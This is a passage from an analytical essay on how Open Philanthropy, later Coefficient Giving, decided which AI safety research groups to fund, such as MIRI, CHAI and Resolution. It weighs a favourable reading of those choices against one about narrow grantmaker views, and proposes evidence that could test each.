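The size of the request explains little about which groups Open Philanthropy funded. MIRI's last grant was worth more per year than CHAI's renewal, but Resolution's was far larger than either. Open Philanthropy could also have supported a few agent foundations researchers for much less than it gave CHAI.

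How the groups communicated is also a weak explanation for which ones were funded. Open Philanthropy thought better of Russell's communication than of MIRI's in 2016, but it still recommended four grants to MIRI. Resolution has also said that it "might need to yell" if it finds only obstacles to alignment, and gave this as a reason to stay independent of AI companies.

The growth in the number of groups Open Philanthropy could fund may have mattered more than any feature of the groups themselves. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), the field was so small in the early years that the organisation mostly funded training programmes and new research centres, and gave them a lot of freedom. A funder with few options can reasonably support a group it has doubts about, but that group has to compete once there are many applicants.

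This would explain why Open Philanthropy appeared to reverse its position. In 2016 it gave MIRI some money partly because the research was hard to judge, but in 2025 it asked more of applicants partly because its staff couldn't judge research on agency. CHAI kept its funding as the field became more crowded, perhaps because of Russell's reputation and the centre's training of new researchers.

### Two readings of the choices

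On a favorable reading, Open Philanthropy backed theory that it had good reason to consider relevant. AI has since advanced through deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had the least hope for agent foundations. The funder published its criteria, and any theorist could try to meet them. It was frank about the limits of its staff's knowledge, and it invited feedback on its priorities when it shared the 2025 guide online. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, staff attributed gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications for most kinds of useful work.

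The less favorable reading is that a small group of people with similar views decided what counted as relevant. In 2025 Open Philanthropy called its list of areas "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". According to *Coefficient Giving*, a page from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, one programme officer for technical AI safety came from the research organisation Apollo Research and another had worked on the robustness and interpretability of machine learning. When Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft of its call in 2021, it said it was "unlikely to add or remove research directions". By 2026 a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes most of the money that donors hope to spend on AI safety as depending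 on a "tiny number" of advisers.

Such a group could also cause the shortage it observes. If staff advise theorists to choose another subject, fewer will send proposals about agency, and staff will have less chance to learn how to judge them. Open Philanthropy could have reduced this problem by hiring outside reviewers, as it did in 2016, though that review took a lot of time and did not settle whether the research mattered for safety.

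The two readings can both be partly true, because people with similar views may still be right. The most useful missing evidence is the record of rejected applications, which Coefficient Giving has not made public. Totals alone would not be enough. If Open Philanthropy had funded 2 of 40 proposals on agency and 10 of 40 on inductive biases, the agency proposals might have been worse, or the staff might have misjudged them. For comparison, UK AISI reported that the first round of its Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Those figures show how strong the competition was, but not whether reviewers were fair to unfamiliar kinds of theory.

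The reasons for each rejection would be more informative, especially if independent theorists then judged the same proposals without knowing who wrote them or what Open Philanthropy had decided. If they mostly agreed with the staff, the favorable reading would be more likely. If they often admired work the staff had rejected as irrelevant, that would support the other reading, though theorists may have their own bias towards theory. A slower test would be to follow rejected projects that found money elsewhere and see whether people working on trained models ever used the results.
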